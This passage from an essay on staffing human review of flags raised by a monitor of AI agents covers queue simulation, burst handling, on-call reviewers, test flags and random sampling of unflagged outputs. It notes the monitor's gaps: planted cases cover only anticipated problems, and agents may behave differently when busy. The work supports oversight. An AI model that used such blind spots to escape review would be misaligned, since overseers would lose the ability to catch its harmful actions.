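Simulation is a better basis for staffing than a formula if the company has logs. A program can replay the arrival times of past flags, draw review times from the records, and test different numbers of reviewers. It should keep flags in their original order, because shuffling them would break up the bursts. For conditions that the logs don't contain, Whitt suggests first drawing an arrival rate and then simulating the queue at that rate. A planner could add a new model that triggers 50 percent more flags, or a day when one reviewer is absent. The simulation should start from the actual backlog and cover a definite period, such as a week, because the queue may never reach its long-run average.

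The logs reflect the staffing at the time, so they can mislead the planner. If agents stop while they wait for review, a better-staffed team would have received more flags than the log shows, so the program has to simulate the agents as well as replay their requests. If reviewers checked less when they were busy, the recorded review times underestimate how long proper checks take. The company could correct for this by timing some careful reviews on quiet days.

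Bursts need a separate calculation, based on the largest burst the company wants to withstand. Starting on all 60 flags in the example within half an hour would take about 25 reviewers, and starting within two hours would take nine. Few companies will keep 25 people ready for this, so they have to reduce the work instead. If the flags share a cause, one decision to pause the agents may deal with all of them, as it could have in OpenAI's tests. If the burst is less urgent than the usual work, reviewers can take ordinary flags first. The ordinary flags then wait 20 minutes on average, with 22 percent waiting over half an hour, and the burst still clears in about 20 hours.

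On-call staff suit the slower swings. If a fourth reviewer joins the three only in the busy spells, about 5 percent of flags wait over half an hour, almost the same as with four reviewers at all times. The company can decide when to call someone in from the length of the queue, which it can see immediately, instead of estimating the rate. When four flags are already waiting, the next one waits 33 minutes on average. Four or more are waiting about 9 percent of the time at 6 flags an hour, compared with 67 percent at 8.4, so a queue of four is a reasonable trigger. For the burst of 60, three extra reviewers who arrive after an hour would cut the time to clear it from 20 hours to less than six.

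Koçağa, Armony and Ward (2014), in *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing*, study a call centre that fixes its own staff in advance and passes calls to an outside firm when it gets too crowded. Mathijsen and colleagues report that square-root staffing comes close to the best result in that study, and they attribute this to its assumption of moderate uncertainty, about as large as the random fluctuation. Outside staff are harder to find for reviewing AI agents' actions than for answering phone calls, because reviewers need access to confidential systems and enough background to recognise an unusual action. A company would have to train its reserve reviewers beforehand and regularly give them some real cases.

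None of these methods measures whether reviewers decide correctly. To check that, a company can add test flags with known answers to the queue, much as hospitals send nurses test alarms. If tests add 5 percent to the queue, the three reviewers get about 50 tests a week, and the share of flags that wait over half an hour rises from 10 to 13 percent. If reviewers judge 45 of the 50 correctly, their true accuracy on such cases is probably between 78 and 97 percent, so the company needs several weeks of tests to detect a moderate decline.

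Staff can also plant test cases earlier, in the agents' activity, to check whether the monitor flags them, as OpenAI's staff did. Planted cases cover only problems somebody has thought of, and reviewers who learn to recognise them will look better than they are.

Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs avoids that bias but takes far more work. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and each check takes 20 minutes, reviewers need an average of 3,300 hours to find one. Lykouris and Weng also warn that reserving a fixed share of reviewers for such labelling wastes capacity when arrivals fluctuate. A company can avoid this waste by saving a random sample from every hour and reviewing it when the queue is short. It should not sample only in quiet hours, because its agents may behave differently when they are busy.
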